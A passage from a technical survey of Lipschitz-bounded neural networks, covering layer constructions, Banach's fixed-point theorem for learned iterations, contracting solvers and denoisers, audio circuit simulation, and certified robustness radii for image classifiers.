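where D is a diagonal matrix with W'W ⪯ D. Simply adding the bounds of the two terms would give more than 1, but the slope restrictions show that the whole layer has the bound 1. Let d be the difference between two inputs, z = W'd the difference before the activation function, and h the difference after it. The squared difference between the outputs is

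‖d‖² − 4z'D⁻¹h + 4h'D⁻¹W'WD⁻¹h ≤ ‖d‖² − 4h'D⁻¹(z − h) ≤ ‖d‖².

The first step uses W'W ⪯ D. The second uses hᵢ(zᵢ − hᵢ) ≥ 0 for each neuron, with the entries of D⁻¹ as multipliers. In one dimension with W = D = 1 and no bias, the layer is x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has slope 1 for x < 0 and −1 for x > 0.

Any formula for a diagonal D with W'W ⪯ D now gives a layer, and two of the choices reproduce earlier designs:

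- D = ‖W‖²I gives the convex potential layer of Meunier and colleagues (2022). Every neuron gets the same value, and each step needs the spectral norm of W.
- Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ|W'W|ᵢⱼ is the choice that Prach and Lampert (2022) made for their almost-orthogonal layer. That layer has no skip connection and multiplies its input by WD^(−1/2), which has spectral norm at most 1 for any admissible D.
- Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ|W'W|ᵢⱼqⱼ/qᵢ, with a free positive number qᵢ for each neuron, gives the SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL.

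The last choice is admissible because x'(D − W'W)x is at least a sum of squares, with one term |W'W|ᵢⱼ(|xᵢ|√(qⱼ/qᵢ) − |xⱼ|√(qᵢ/qⱼ))² for each pair of neurons. Setting all the q's equal shows that the almost-orthogonal choice is admissible too. If W'W has rows (1, 1) and (1, 4), the convex potential layer divides both neurons' contributions by about 4.3. The almost-orthogonal choice divides them by 2 and 5, and the SLL with q₂ = q₁/2 divides them by 1.5 and 6. Training can therefore adjust the q's to restrain some neurons more and others less.

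Each training step requires one multiplication of W' by W and some sums. In timings by Araujo and colleagues, an SLL network with 41 million parameters took 20 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, while an orthogonal network based on the Cayley transform took 30 seconds with 21 million. The bound holds at every step, but it is imposed on each layer separately, so an SLL network can't offset a large stretch in one layer with a small one in the next, as the Sandwich construction does. In the square-wave test with a cap of 10, SLL networks reached 67.9% of the cap.

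The guarantee depends on using exactly this D. The original code added 10⁻⁶ to each qᵢ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes D too small for any neuron whose qᵢ shrinks towards zero during training. With a single neuron and q = 10⁻⁶, D is half its correct value, and the layer above becomes x − 4ReLU(x), which has slope −3 for positive x. Kai Hu and colleagues found the error. In an erratum of October 2023, Araujo and colleagues corrected the code and published new results, with lower certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at the larger radii. One correction replaces each qᵢ with its exponential, which can't be zero. The other trains with the old formula and switches to the exact one for evaluation, so the bound holds only then.

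### Checking random directions

For still larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues also proposed RS-LMI, which replaces the guarantee with an estimate. Each layer gets a number τ that should satisfy W'W ⪯ τI, and the product of the √τ's serves as the network's bound. To save time, the method tests this inequality only on a small set of random directions, which are drawn once and form the columns of a matrix G. The test is G'(τI − W'W)G ⪰ 0, and its size is the number of directions instead of the width of the layer. A penalty in the loss discourages violations, so each training step requires only small eigenvalue computations, without a semidefinite solver.

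| Data and network | Method | Accuracy | Reported bound | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six layers | GloRo | 77% | 35.5 | 5,520 s | 0.51 GB |
| | LipDiff | 80% | 14.8 | 2,777 s | 60 GB |
| | RS-LMI | 83.1% | 13.6 | 1,102 s | 0.24 GB |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | GloRo | 35.5% | 195,633 | 2,157 s | 5.3 GB |
| | LipDiff | 66% | 52,546 | 29,648 s | 117 GB |
| | RS-LMI | 63% | 65,464 | 1,533 s | 5.4 GB |

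GloRo uses the product bound, and LipDiff rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem. RS-LMI needs much less time and memory than LipDiff, but its bounds call for more caution than ul Abdeen and colleagues give them, because it approximates the product bound rather than LipSDP's. They present the method as a decomposition of LipSDP into separate layers, with a theorem that LipSDP's bound equals the product of the spectral norms, but the pair of layers that undo each other's stretching shows that the two are not equal in general. RS-LMI may still be a good training method, since *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* reports good results from training on the product bound alone.

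The random test is a more serious weakness. A matrix W that sends every direction in G to zero passes with τ = 0, however much it stretches directions outside G. Because the directions stay fixed during training, the penalty doesn't restrain growth outside them. Ul Abdeen and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to claim that the bound holds with high probability, but that lemma concerns vectors chosen independently of the random directions, and here the weights adapt to G over thousands of steps. The reported values are therefore estimates until someone computes the spectral norm of each trained layer, which takes one singular value computation per layer.

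Even if the ImageNet figure is a valid bound, it guarantees very little. With L = 65,464, a change of length 0.001 in the input could move the scores by up to about 65.

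## What Banach's theorem guarantees about a learned iteration

Several of these training methods keep a network's Lipschitz bound below a chosen value throughout training. If that value is below 1 and the network's output can serve as its next input, a theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922 guarantees that applying the network repeatedly converges to a single limit. The theorem also gives numerical bounds, from which a user can work out when to stop and how far the limit can be from the right answer.

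### The theorem and its proof

Let X be a non-empty complete metric space and f a map from X to itself with a Lipschitz bound ρ below 1. Then f has exactly one fixed point, meaning a point x* with f(x*) = x*, and the iteration x_{k+1} = f(x_k) converges to it from every starting point. A metric space is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually stay arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space.

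The proof compares successive steps. Each step is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so

‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖ ≤ ρᵏ‖x₁ − x₀‖.

The total length of all steps after the k-th iterate is therefore at most

(ρᵏ + ρᵏ⁺¹ + …)‖x₁ − x₀‖ = ρᵏ‖x₁ − x₀‖/(1 − ρ),

which goes to zero as k grows. The iterates bunch together, and by completeness they have a limit x*. Since f is continuous, f(x_k) converges to f(x*). But f(x_k) is x_{k+1}, which converges to x*, so f(x*) = x*. If y* were another fixed point, then ‖x* − y*‖ = ‖f(x*) − f(y*)‖ ≤ ρ‖x* − y*‖, which is only possible if the distance is zero.

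### What happens when a premise fails

The completeness condition usually holds for neural networks, because the space of all vectors of n real numbers is complete, and so is every closed subset of it. Without completeness, a contraction may have no fixed point. For example, the map x/2 is a contraction on the numbers greater than 0 and at most 1, but its iterates approach 0, which is outside that set.

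The requirement that f map the space into itself matters when f is a contraction only in some region. The map x/2 + 2 halves distances on the interval from 0 to 1, but it sends the whole interval to numbers of at least 2, so it has no fixed point there. The cosine isn't a contraction on the whole line, because its slope reaches 1. But it sends every number into the interval from −1 to 1, where it is a contraction because its slope never exceeds 0.85 in size. Repeatedly taking the cosine therefore leads to 0.739… from any starting number.

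For a ball of radius r around the starting point x₀, there is a simple test. If f contracts by ρ inside the ball and the first step is no longer than (1 − ρ)r, then f maps the ball into itself, since for any x in the ball

‖f(x) − x₀‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ + ‖f(x₀) − x₀‖ ≤ ρr + (1 − ρ)r = r.

*Lock-in EP* (2026), which presents a training algorithm for oscillatory hardware, relies on a region of this kind. Each part of the hardware settles in response to a drive from the neighbouring layers, and a weak drive makes the response very sensitive. The contraction lemma covers a closed set of states on which every drive has size at least μ. The contraction factor, which must be below 1, is 2w cos(π/(L + 1))/μ, where L is the number of layers and w bounds how strongly neighbouring layers influence each other. The lemma also assumes that the update maps this set into itself, which anyone using the guarantee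 has to establish separately. If an iterate leaves the set, some drives may be smaller than μ, and the lemma no longer guarantees contraction.

A factor of exactly 1 doesn't guarantee convergence, even when there is a unique fixed point. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees preserves every distance and leaves only the origin in place, so any other point circles forever. Averaging each point with its rotated version gives a contraction with factor √½, or about 0.71, so the averaged iteration spirals into the origin. Convergence can also fail when every distance shrinks but no single ρ below 1 bounds the factor for all pairs of points. On the numbers from 1 upwards, the map x + 1/x brings any two points closer together, but its slope, 1 − 1/x², gets arbitrarily close to 1, and the iterates grow without limit.

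Finally, all the steps must contract in the same norm. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0.1, 0) is a contraction in a weighted norm, as shown in the section on networks fed their own output, and its transpose is a contraction in a different one. Alternating between the two matrices multiplies the second coordinate by 4 every two steps. A program that switches between two networks, or changes a network's weights as it runs, therefore needs a single norm in which every network or set of weights it uses is a contraction.

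A guarantee in a weighted norm must also be converted before it bounds Euclidean distances. Two vectors with the same length in the norm √(0.05x₁² + x₂²) can have Euclidean lengths that differ by a factor of √20, about 4.5. The Euclidean error after k steps is therefore at most 4.5ρᵏ times its starting value, and it may rise before it falls.

### Bounds for someone who runs the iteration

Each step multiplies the distance to the limit by at most ρ, so ‖x_k − x*‖ ≤ ρᵏ‖x₀ − x*‖. Reducing the distance a millionfold takes at most ln(10⁶)/ln(1/ρ) steps, rounded up, which is 132 for ρ = 0.9.

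The distance ‖x₀ − x*‖ is unknown during a run, but the length of the last step is known. By the triangle inequality,

‖x_{k+1} − x*‖ ≤ ρ‖x_k − x*‖ ≤ ρ(‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖ + ‖x_{k+1} − x*‖),

and solving for the distance gives

‖x_{k+1} − x*‖ ≤ (ρ/(1 − ρ))‖x_{k+1} − x_k‖.

Many programs stop when the last step is shorter than some tolerance. With a contraction factor of ρ = 0.99, the result may still be up to 99 times the tolerance away from the limit.

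Most learned iterations also take an outside input u, such as a measurement, that stays fixed while the iteration runs. Suppose that changing u to v moves f(x, u) by at most ℓ‖u − v‖ for every x. Then the two fixed points satisfy

‖x*(u) − x*(v)‖ ≤ ρ‖x*(u) − x*(v)‖ + ℓ‖u − v‖,

so the limit moves by at most ℓ/(1 − ρ) times the change in the input. The map 0.9x + u attains this bound, since its fixed point is 10u. Repeating a map that passes on a small change in its input can thus produce a much larger change in the final answer.

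The same reasoning bounds the distance to the true answer. Let a be the true answer and let ε = ‖f(a) − a‖. If f imitates an exact method that leaves a unchanged, ε is the learned map's error at a. Then

‖x* − a‖ ≤ ‖f(x*) − f(a)‖ + ‖f(a) − a‖ ≤ ρ‖x* − a‖ + ε,

which gives ‖x* − a‖ ≤ ε/(1 − ρ). For example, suppose that the true answer is 1 and the network has learned the map 0.9x + 0.11. It turns 1 into 1.01, an error of only 0.01, but its fixed point is 1.1, ten times as far off.

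| Factor ρ | Steps for a millionfold reduction | Largest distance to the limit, in lengths of the last step | Largest distance to the true answer, in multiples of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 132 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,375 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 13,809 | 999 | 1,000 |

All of these are worst cases. A trained network may contract much faster than its bound suggests, particularly if the bound is a product of spectral norms.

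### A unique limit can be the wrong one

The theorem doesn't involve the true answer. A network that ignores its input, for example, reaches a unique fixed point in one step, whatever the right answer is. Running the iteration longer doesn't correct this, because it only brings the iterates closer to x*. The triangle inequality again shows that x* is at least ε/(1 + ρ) away from the true answer, so any error of the learned map at the true answer guarantees an error in the limit.

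If a problem has two correct answers a and b for the same input, a contraction cannot have both as fixed points. The distances it moves a and b add up to at least (1 − ρ)‖a − b‖, where ρ is the contraction factor. For example, x² = 4 has the solutions 2 and −2, so a map with ρ = 0.9 must move them by a total of at least 0.4. The iteration still converges to one number from every starting point, and its convergence gives no sign that a solution is missing.

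Brau and colleagues similarly point out that a classifier's prediction can be certified as robust and still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the prediction is stable.

One can measure ε directly on test problems with known answers. For a new problem the answer is unknown, but one can often substitute the limit into the original equation and check how closely it satisfies the equation. This check needs information about the problem that the contraction guarantee doesn't contain.

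### A network in place of Newton's method

The contracting solver of Chevalier and colleagues is a good test of these ideas, because an exact solver was available for comparison. They wanted to speed up the simulation of systems described by a differential equation dx/dt = g(x). An implicit method advances the state from x to the next time step by solving an equation. In the trapezoidal rule, the new state is

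x + (Δt/2)(k₁ + k),

where k₁ = g(x) is the known rate of change at the start of the step and k is the unknown rate at its end. Since k depends on the new state, which depends on k, it has to satisfy

r(k) = k − g(x + (Δt/2)(k₁ + k)) = 0.

Newton's method repeats the update k ← k − J(k)⁻¹r(k), where J is the matrix of derivatives of r. The program has to solve a linear system with J several times in every time step, and each solve takes time that grows with the cube of the number of state variables.

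Chevalier and colleagues replaced the whole update with a ReLU network, k ← Φ(k, x), trained on steps taken by Newton's method. The state x enters through a separate matrix in the first layer and stays fixed while k changes. For Banach's theorem to apply, the map from k to Φ(k, x) must therefore be a contraction for each fixed x. The matrix that multiplies x doesn't need to be bounded for convergence, but it affects how strongly the resulting k responds to x.

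Chevalier and colleagues used a block matrix inequality to keep the spectral norm of every weight matrix on the path from k to the output below 1. After each training update, their method replaces these matrices with the nearest ones that satisfy the inequality. It finds them with CVXPY Layers, a tool that embeds a convex optimisation problem in a network and lets gradients pass through its solution. They added columns to non-square matrices to make them square. Clipping the singular values would have given the same nearest matrices without a semidefinite solver.

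Limiting the norm of every layer is stricter than Banach's theorem requires, since a product of norms below 1 is enough. Two layers with norms of 2 and 0.4 would also form a contraction. The printed formula also ends with a ReLU, so k could not have negative entries. An oscillator needs rates of both signs, so a working network needs a linear last layer or shifted outputs, neither of which changes the Lipschitz bound.

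The training target also matters. Newton's method isn't a contraction everywhere, and Chevalier and colleagues assumed time steps and starting points for which it is. Near a solution, it converges faster than a map with a fixed ρ, because the derivative of its update is proportional to the residual r(k), so its local contraction factor goes to zero as the residual does.

Chevalier and colleagues tested contracting networks on three systems: a cubic oscillator with two state variables, a system with three that undergoes a Hopf bifurcation (a change from settling down to oscillating), and the Kundur model of an electrical power grid, which has ten state variables. Each system had 50 trajectories for training and 50 new ones for testing. The contracting networks had four hidden layers, with 40, 50 and 100 neurons per layer for the three systems, respectively. Each was compared with an unconstrained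 network of the same size, trained to the same loss.

The table gives the results for the cubic oscillator. The error is the Euclidean norm of the errors in one state variable over a whole trajectory. The last column counts passes through the network, or Newton iterations, over the trajectory.

| Solver | Mean test error | Largest test error | Iterations per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting network | 0.73 | 4.09 | 13,177 on average |
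| Unconstrained network | 8.76 | 21.90 | 213,619 on average |
| Network with true residual | 0.00098 | 0.0027 | not given |
| Newton's method | reference | reference | 8,950 at most |

The constraint reduced the mean error by a factor of 12 and the number of passes by a factor of 16. Both networks had the same training loss, so they imitated single Newton steps about equally well, but their results differed when they ran repeatedly. This fits the bound ε/(1 − ρ), which limits how much repetition can magnify a small error in a contraction. An unconstrained network has no such limit. On the power grid, the contracting network was also about ten times as accurate as the unconstrained one. Chevalier and colleagues don't claim a clear advantage for the Hopf system.

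The guarantee covers only the search for k within one time step. Each step starts from the state computed in the previous one, so errors can accumulate along the trajectory even if every search converges. The contracting network's mean error was 0.73 on the test trajectories and 0.37 on the training trajectories, which suggests that the learned map was less accurate in states it hadn't seen.

The case against the contracting solver comes from the same paper. The network with the true residual in the table is a second solver by Chevalier and colleagues, which uses the update

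k ← k − ‖r(k)‖Φ(r(k)/‖r(k)‖, k, x).

Here the network only approximates multiplication by J⁻¹, while the program evaluates r exactly at every step. When r(k) is zero, the iterate stops changing, however inaccurate the network is, so the true solution is always a fixed point and ε is zero there. A bad network can still slow the iteration, make it diverge, or stop it at another point where Φ is zero, and the design rules out none of these failures. In the experiments, the iteration converged reliably.

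The solver with the true residual had a mean error on the cubic oscillator about 750 times smaller than the contracting network's. Chevalier and colleagues report that it also needed about a fifth as many neurons, and their layer sizes for the cubic oscillator give 30 hidden neurons against 160. The contracting solver was slower than Newton's method, which defeats the purpose of replacing it. The solver with the true residual took 65% longer than Newton's method on the cubic oscillator, about the same time on the Hopf system, and 31% less on the power grid, at 0.075 milliseconds per time step instead of 0.108. Its advantage should grow with the size of the system, because the computation needed to run a network grows with the square of its width, while that for Newton's linear solve grows with the cube of the number of variables.

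For this application, evaluating the equation was more useful than a proof of convergence. A contracting network makes more sense when no residual is available, such as when the only data are recorded solver steps.

### Recovering images and sound

Plug-and-play methods combine a learned component with an exact model of the measurement, so they avoid part of this problem. The task is to recover a signal x, such as an image, from a blurred or noisy measurement. A data term f(x) measures how badly x fits the measurement. The algorithm alternates between a step that improves the fit and a step in which a denoiser H, usually a neural network, removes noise. The simplest version is

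x ← H(x − α∇f(x)),

where α is the step size and ∇f the gradient of the data term. The operator that must contract is this whole update. The denoiser need not be a contraction if the data step contracts enough to compensate.

Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge with Properly Trained Denoisers*, put the condition on the part of the signal that the denoiser removes. They require the residual map, H(x) − x, to have a Lipschitz bound C. The denoiser itself then has the bound 1 + C. If the curvature of the data term lies between μ > 0 and M in every direction, the gradient step has the bound max(|1 − αμ|, |1 − αM|), so the factor for the whole update is

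max(|1 − αμ|, |1 − αM|) × (1 + C).

With μ = 1, M = 3 and α = ½, the gradient step halves distances, and adding a denoiser with C = 0.5 gives the full iteration a contraction factor of 0.75. A suitable α exists whenever C is below 2μ/(M − μ), which equals 1 here. If μ is only a hundredth of M, C must be below about 0.02, so the denoiser can hardly change its input.

A version based on ADMM needs only C < 1. Its data step P looks for a signal that fits the measurement but stays close to the current one, and α now sets how much the fit counts. The operator that must contract is

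T(z) = ½z + ½(2H − I)(2P − I)z,

where I leaves its input unchanged and z is an auxiliary variable from which P computes the signal. Ryu and colleagues proved the factor

(1 + C + Cαμ + 2C²αμ)/(1 + αμ + 2Cαμ),

which is below 1 if α is greater than C/(μ(1 + C − 2C²)).

Both results need the data term to be strongly convex (μ > 0). As Ryu and colleagues acknowledge, this excludes compressed sensing, sparse interpolation and super-resolution. In these problems the measurement leaves x undetermined in some directions, and moving x along them doesn't change the data term.

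A common normalisation method can fail to enforce the bound on C because it treats a convolution's kernel as an ordinary matrix, which underestimates the layer's spectral norm. When Ryu and colleagues used it to train a four-layer denoiser, the layers had norms of 3.01, 2.96, 2.82 and 1.31 instead of 1. The product of these norms is about 33, so the method provided no useful bound. They therefore normalised by an estimate of the convolution's own norm.

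Two non-expansive steps can form a contraction even without a strongly convex data term, if the two steps don't preserve any of the same differences between inputs. Suppose a camera records only the first pixel of a two-pixel image, and the data step halves differences in that pixel and leaves the second unchanged. The denoiser replaces the pair (p, q) with (0.75p + 0.25q, 0.25p + 0.75q), which preserves only changes that affect both pixels equally. Each step has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, but their composition has a constant of about 0.83. *On the Contractivity of Plug-and-Play Operators* (Athalye, Chaudhury and Kumar, 2023) uses Banach's theorem to prove convergence at a fixed rate for inpainting (filling in missing pixels) with denoisers that average pixels using kernel weights.

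Another option is to make the denoiser itself a contraction. For a convex data term, the step P is non-expansive, so applying the denoiser and then P gives a contraction even without strong convexity. *Stabilizing Deep Reconstruction Operators with Contractive Anchoring* (2026) uses this order and reports better results than classical denoisers, including the strong BM3D method. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (2026) builds contractive denoisers by composing layers with controlled spectral norms. But a contraction has only one fixed point, so the denoiser must change every clean image except at most one. For two clean images a distance d apart, the sizes of the two changes add up to at least (1 − ρ)d. This bound is small if ρ is close to 1, but then the guaranteed convergence is slow. Ryu and colleagues' condition doesn't force this compromise,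 because a denoiser that leaves all clean images unchanged can still have a small C.

Matsumoto, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *LipsAM*, applied the ADMM version to speech recorded in a reverberant room. Audio networks often work on a spectrogram, which has a complex number for each short time interval and frequency, and change only the sizes of these numbers, not their phases. Such a network can have an infinite Lipschitz constant even if the map from old sizes to new ones has a small one. For example, adding 1 to every size sends a tiny positive number to just above 1 and a tiny negative one to just below −1. *LipsAM* proves that the whole network has a finite Lipschitz constant exactly when the map of sizes does and keeps every zero entry at zero. One way to keep zeros at zero is to cap each new size at the old one.

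They then divided the network's output by its known Lipschitz bound and multiplied it by C = 0.99. The denoiser subtracts the result from its input, so its residual map has a Lipschitz bound of 0.99. Reverberation can nearly erase some frequencies, which would leave the data term with too little positive curvature to be useful, so they added 0.0025‖x‖² to it. This makes μ at least 0.005.

In the experiment, which used ten speech recordings, the change between successive iterates fell to about 10⁻¹², whereas with unconstrained networks it didn't shrink. This convergence was much faster than the theorem guarantees. Matsumoto and colleagues set α only 1% above the minimum, and with μ = 0.005 the formula of Ryu and colleagues then gives a contraction factor of about 0.9999. They measured the sound quality after 1,200 iterations, over which this factor guarantees that the distance to the limit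 shrinks by only about 11%.

The unconstrained networks also recovered the speech better, even though their iterations never converged. The constrained ones did only slightly better than soft-thresholding, a classical denoiser with one adjustable parameter. Matsumoto and colleagues attribute this to the constraint, which limits what the networks can represent. They suggest trying other convergence conditions, and their experiment gives a good reason to, since listeners care about sound quality rather than how closely the last iterates agree.

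### Simulating audio circuits

In the simulation of analogue audio equipment, contraction is less of an artificial restriction, because many electrical components already have the required property. Wave digital filters describe each component by two waves instead of its voltage v and current i:

a = v + Zi, b = v − Zi,

where Z is a positive number that the engineer can choose for each component. The component receives a and returns b = f(a), and the wiring combines the returned waves and sends back a = Sb, with a fixed matrix S. If the circuit has several nonlinear components, such as diodes, the program has to find waves that satisfy all these equations at once. The scattering iterative method repeats

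a ← Sf(a)

for every sample of the audio signal until the voltages stop changing. The operator that must contract is Sf, the components and the wiring together.

If v increases with i at the rate R, the slope of f is (R − Z)/(R + Z), which lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every positive R. An ordinary neural network trained to imitate a diode may not have this property. In *Wave Digital Modeling of Circuits with Multiple One-Port Nonlinearities*, Massi, Manino and Bernardini (2024) therefore used a network with orthogonal weight matrices and multiplied its output by c = 0.99975, so that its slope can't exceed c in absolute value.

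Their convergence proof checks the eigenvalues of Sf's derivative matrix at each point, which isn't sufficient for a nonlinear map in general. An energy argument supplies the missing step. The difference a²/Z − b²/Z equals 4vi, four times the power entering the component. Wiring that loses no energy therefore preserves the sum of all a²/Z, so S preserves lengths in the norm weighted by 1/Z. Each component acts on only one wave, so f shrinks every difference by at least the factor c in the same norm, and Sf therefore contracts by c. This requires Z to stay fixed during the iteration, which it does because the method changes Z only between audio samples.

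Massi and colleagues simulated a ring modulator, an effect that multiplies two signals using 13 components, four of them diodes. They measured the slopes of their network and an ordinary network on more than a billion random samples.

| | Bounded network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error on the diode data | 1.26 × 10⁻³ | 9.89 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Largest slope found | 0.999747 | 1.288187 |
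| Relative squared error of the circuit's output | 1.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.43 × 10⁻⁴ |

The ordinary network fitted the diode over a thousand times better than the bounded network but broke the slope condition. In the complete circuit, both simulations closely matched a reference simulation, and the bounded network's was slightly more accurate. Although the ordinary network's simulation worked in this test, without the slope condition there is no guarantee that it will work for other signals or circuits.

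A factor of 0.99975 guarantees only very slow convergence, since reducing the error a millionfold could take up to about 55,000 steps. Convergence is faster when Z is close to R, because the slope of f is then close to zero. Massi and colleagues estimated R from the network's slope s as Z(1 + s)/(1 − s) and used the result as the next Z. The Lipschitz bound also helps here, because it rules out slopes above 1, which would make the estimate negative. With this adjustment the method needed 7 iterations per sample on average, compared with 37 for a fixed Z, and ran 1.92 times as fast even though it had to compute the slopes.

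A program can sometimes avoid the iteration. Giampiccolo, Torres and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, treated all the nonlinear components in part of a synthesizer's filter as one block and trained a single network to compute all its returned waves. They replaced the components' separate values of Z with a matrix, chosen so that the wiring doesn't immediately send the block's output back to it. If such a matrix exists for the circuit, there is no loop to solve, so the program runs the network once per sample and the network needs no contraction condition.

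## From a Lipschitz bound to certified robustness against adversarial inputs

A classifier runs once per image, so the concern is robustness to adversarial examples rather than convergence. An adversarial example is a slightly altered image x + δ that the classifier assigns to a different class from the original image x. A Lipschitz bound and the classifier's scores for x together give a certified radius around x within which no adversarial example exists.

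### The certified radius

Let F(x) be the vector of scores, one per class, and let L be a Lipschitz bound for F. Suppose class A has the highest score and B is any other class. To change the answer to B, δ has to close the gap between the two scores. This gap is the product of F(x) with a vector that has 1 in position A, −1 in position B and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, and a product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. So when x moves by δ, the gap changes by at most

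√2‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ √2L‖δ‖.

Class A stays ahead of B as long as this is less than the original gap. The smallest gap is the one to the runner-up, called the margin M, so no change shorter than

M/(√2L)

can alter the predicted class. Araujo and colleagues credit this certificate to a 2018 paper by Yusuke Tsuzuku and colleagues.

For example, if L = 1 and the scores are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, the margin M is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.495. L and M alone aren't enough to certify a larger radius, because the network might just return its input. In that case, lowering the first number by 0.35 and raising the second by 0.35 produces a tie, and the length of this change is 0.35√2, which equals the certified radius.

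The proof requires L to be a true upper bound, so an estimate from sampled inputs is not enough. If L is only valid within a distance R of x, the certified radius is the smaller of R and M/(√2L). The √2 is specific to Euclidean distance, and Luo and colleagues prove a version for other norms. For example, if the size of a change is measured by its largest absolute entry, the denominator is 2L, with L measured in the same norm.

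Bounding each gap directly sometimes gives a larger radius and never a smaller one, because √2L is already a valid Lipschitz bound for every gap. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) treats every rival class as a separate two-class problem and takes the smallest of the resulting radii.

A deployed classifier may see only the altered image, but the certificate still helps. If the altered image has certified radius r and the attacker changed the original by less than r, the original lies within that radius, so the classifier gives both images the same class.

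The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image that the network classifies differently. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks, called signed distance classifiers, designed to make the radius equal to this distance. Each network outputs a single score whose gradient has length 1 everywhere near the decision boundary, so the score's absolute value there is the distance to the boundary.

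### Why a large margin is not enough

Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary image network, a ResNet-56, with a network whose Lipschitz bound is 1, on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. The ResNet has a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, but its answer provably stays the same within a certified radius of about 0.24.

The ResNet's scores fall so quickly that its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. No valid method can certify a radius above 0.07, because an adversarial example lies that close, so certifying a larger radius requires changing the network rather than estimating its constant more tightly.

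A low Lipschitz bound doesn't guarantee useful certificates either. A network that gives every class nearly the same score has tiny margins, so its certificates are correct but cover only perturbations too small to matter.

Contraction does not make a network robust either. If an implicit network's update has contraction factor ρ = 0.95 and Lipschitz constant ℓ = 1 with respect to the input, the bound ℓ/(1 − ρ) from the previous section allows the equilibrium to move twenty times as far as the input. A classifier that reads its scores directly from the equilibrium then has L = 20, and a margin of 0.7 certifies a radius of only 0.025. If the contraction holds in a weighted norm that differs from the Euclidean norm by a factor of up to 4.5, as in an earlier example, L rises to about 89 and the radius falls to 0.0055. Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks avoid this loss by directly bounding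 the Lipschitz constant of the map from input to output.

### Training for margin

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the correct class's exponentiated score becomes a larger share of the sum over all classes. An ordinary network can lower this loss by scaling up all its scores, which doesn't change the certified radius. With L fixed, the network can't do this, and the choice of loss determines how it distributes its margins.

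The simplest choice is the hinge loss, max(0, √2Lε − M), where ε is the target radius and M is now the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. An image adds nothing to this loss once its certified radius reaches ε. A smoother alternative subtracts an offset, typically √2Lε, from the correct class's score and divides the scores by a temperature t before computing cross-entropy. The loss is then low only if the correct class leads by at least the offset. At low temperatures this loss approaches the hinge loss, while at higher temperatures it keeps falling as the margin grows past the target. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

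GloRo, the training method that served as a baseline for RS-LMI, adds an extra "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2Lε. The network abstains unless the top class leads the runner-up by more than √2Lε, which is the condition for a certificate at radius ε. In the example with scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, the abstain score for ε = 0.14 is 1.6, so the network answers. For ε = 0.5 it is 2.107, so the network abstains. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the abstain class. A later loss, EMMA, adjusts the offset for each image according to which classes are close rivals.

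No loss can give every image a large radius. If two images a distance d apart get different classes, their certified regions can't overlap, so their radii add up to at most d. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore reduces the loss for images that already have large margins, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others. An earlier method subtracted a multiple of the margin from the loss, so it kept rewarding larger margins on images that were already safe. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the earlier method and 0.284 with the new loss. The radii also varied less with the new loss than with the earlier method.

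More training images also help, even generated ones. Lai and colleagues added four million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to the CIFAR-10 training data. Their network's certified accuracy at radius 0.14 rose from 70.6% to 78.3%, and its ordinary accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.2%. Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy. At that rate, each further gain of five points would require generating twice as many images as the one before.

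Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that the leading Lipschitz-bounded networks tended to underfit, meaning they couldn't fit even their training data well. Larger networks have since had the opposite problem. When LipNeXt grew from 64 million to 256 million parameters without generated data, its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but its certified accuracy at radius 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting on a small dataset, and training with generated images reversed it.

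### Certified accuracy on standard images

Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. Ordinary accuracy, often called clean accuracy, is certified accuracy at radius zero.

Most papers scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and use the radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. A change of length 36/255 can alter one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 0.65 levels each.

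Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) made the fairest early comparison of layers in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*. They gave seven types of layer the same architecture, loss and optimiser, and 24 hours of training on one graphics processor. They tried up to four network sizes for each type and searched for good training settings. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 36/255 for five of the seven types, each at its best size. Tiny-ImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes.

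| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skew orthogonal convolution | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| Convex potential layer | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% |
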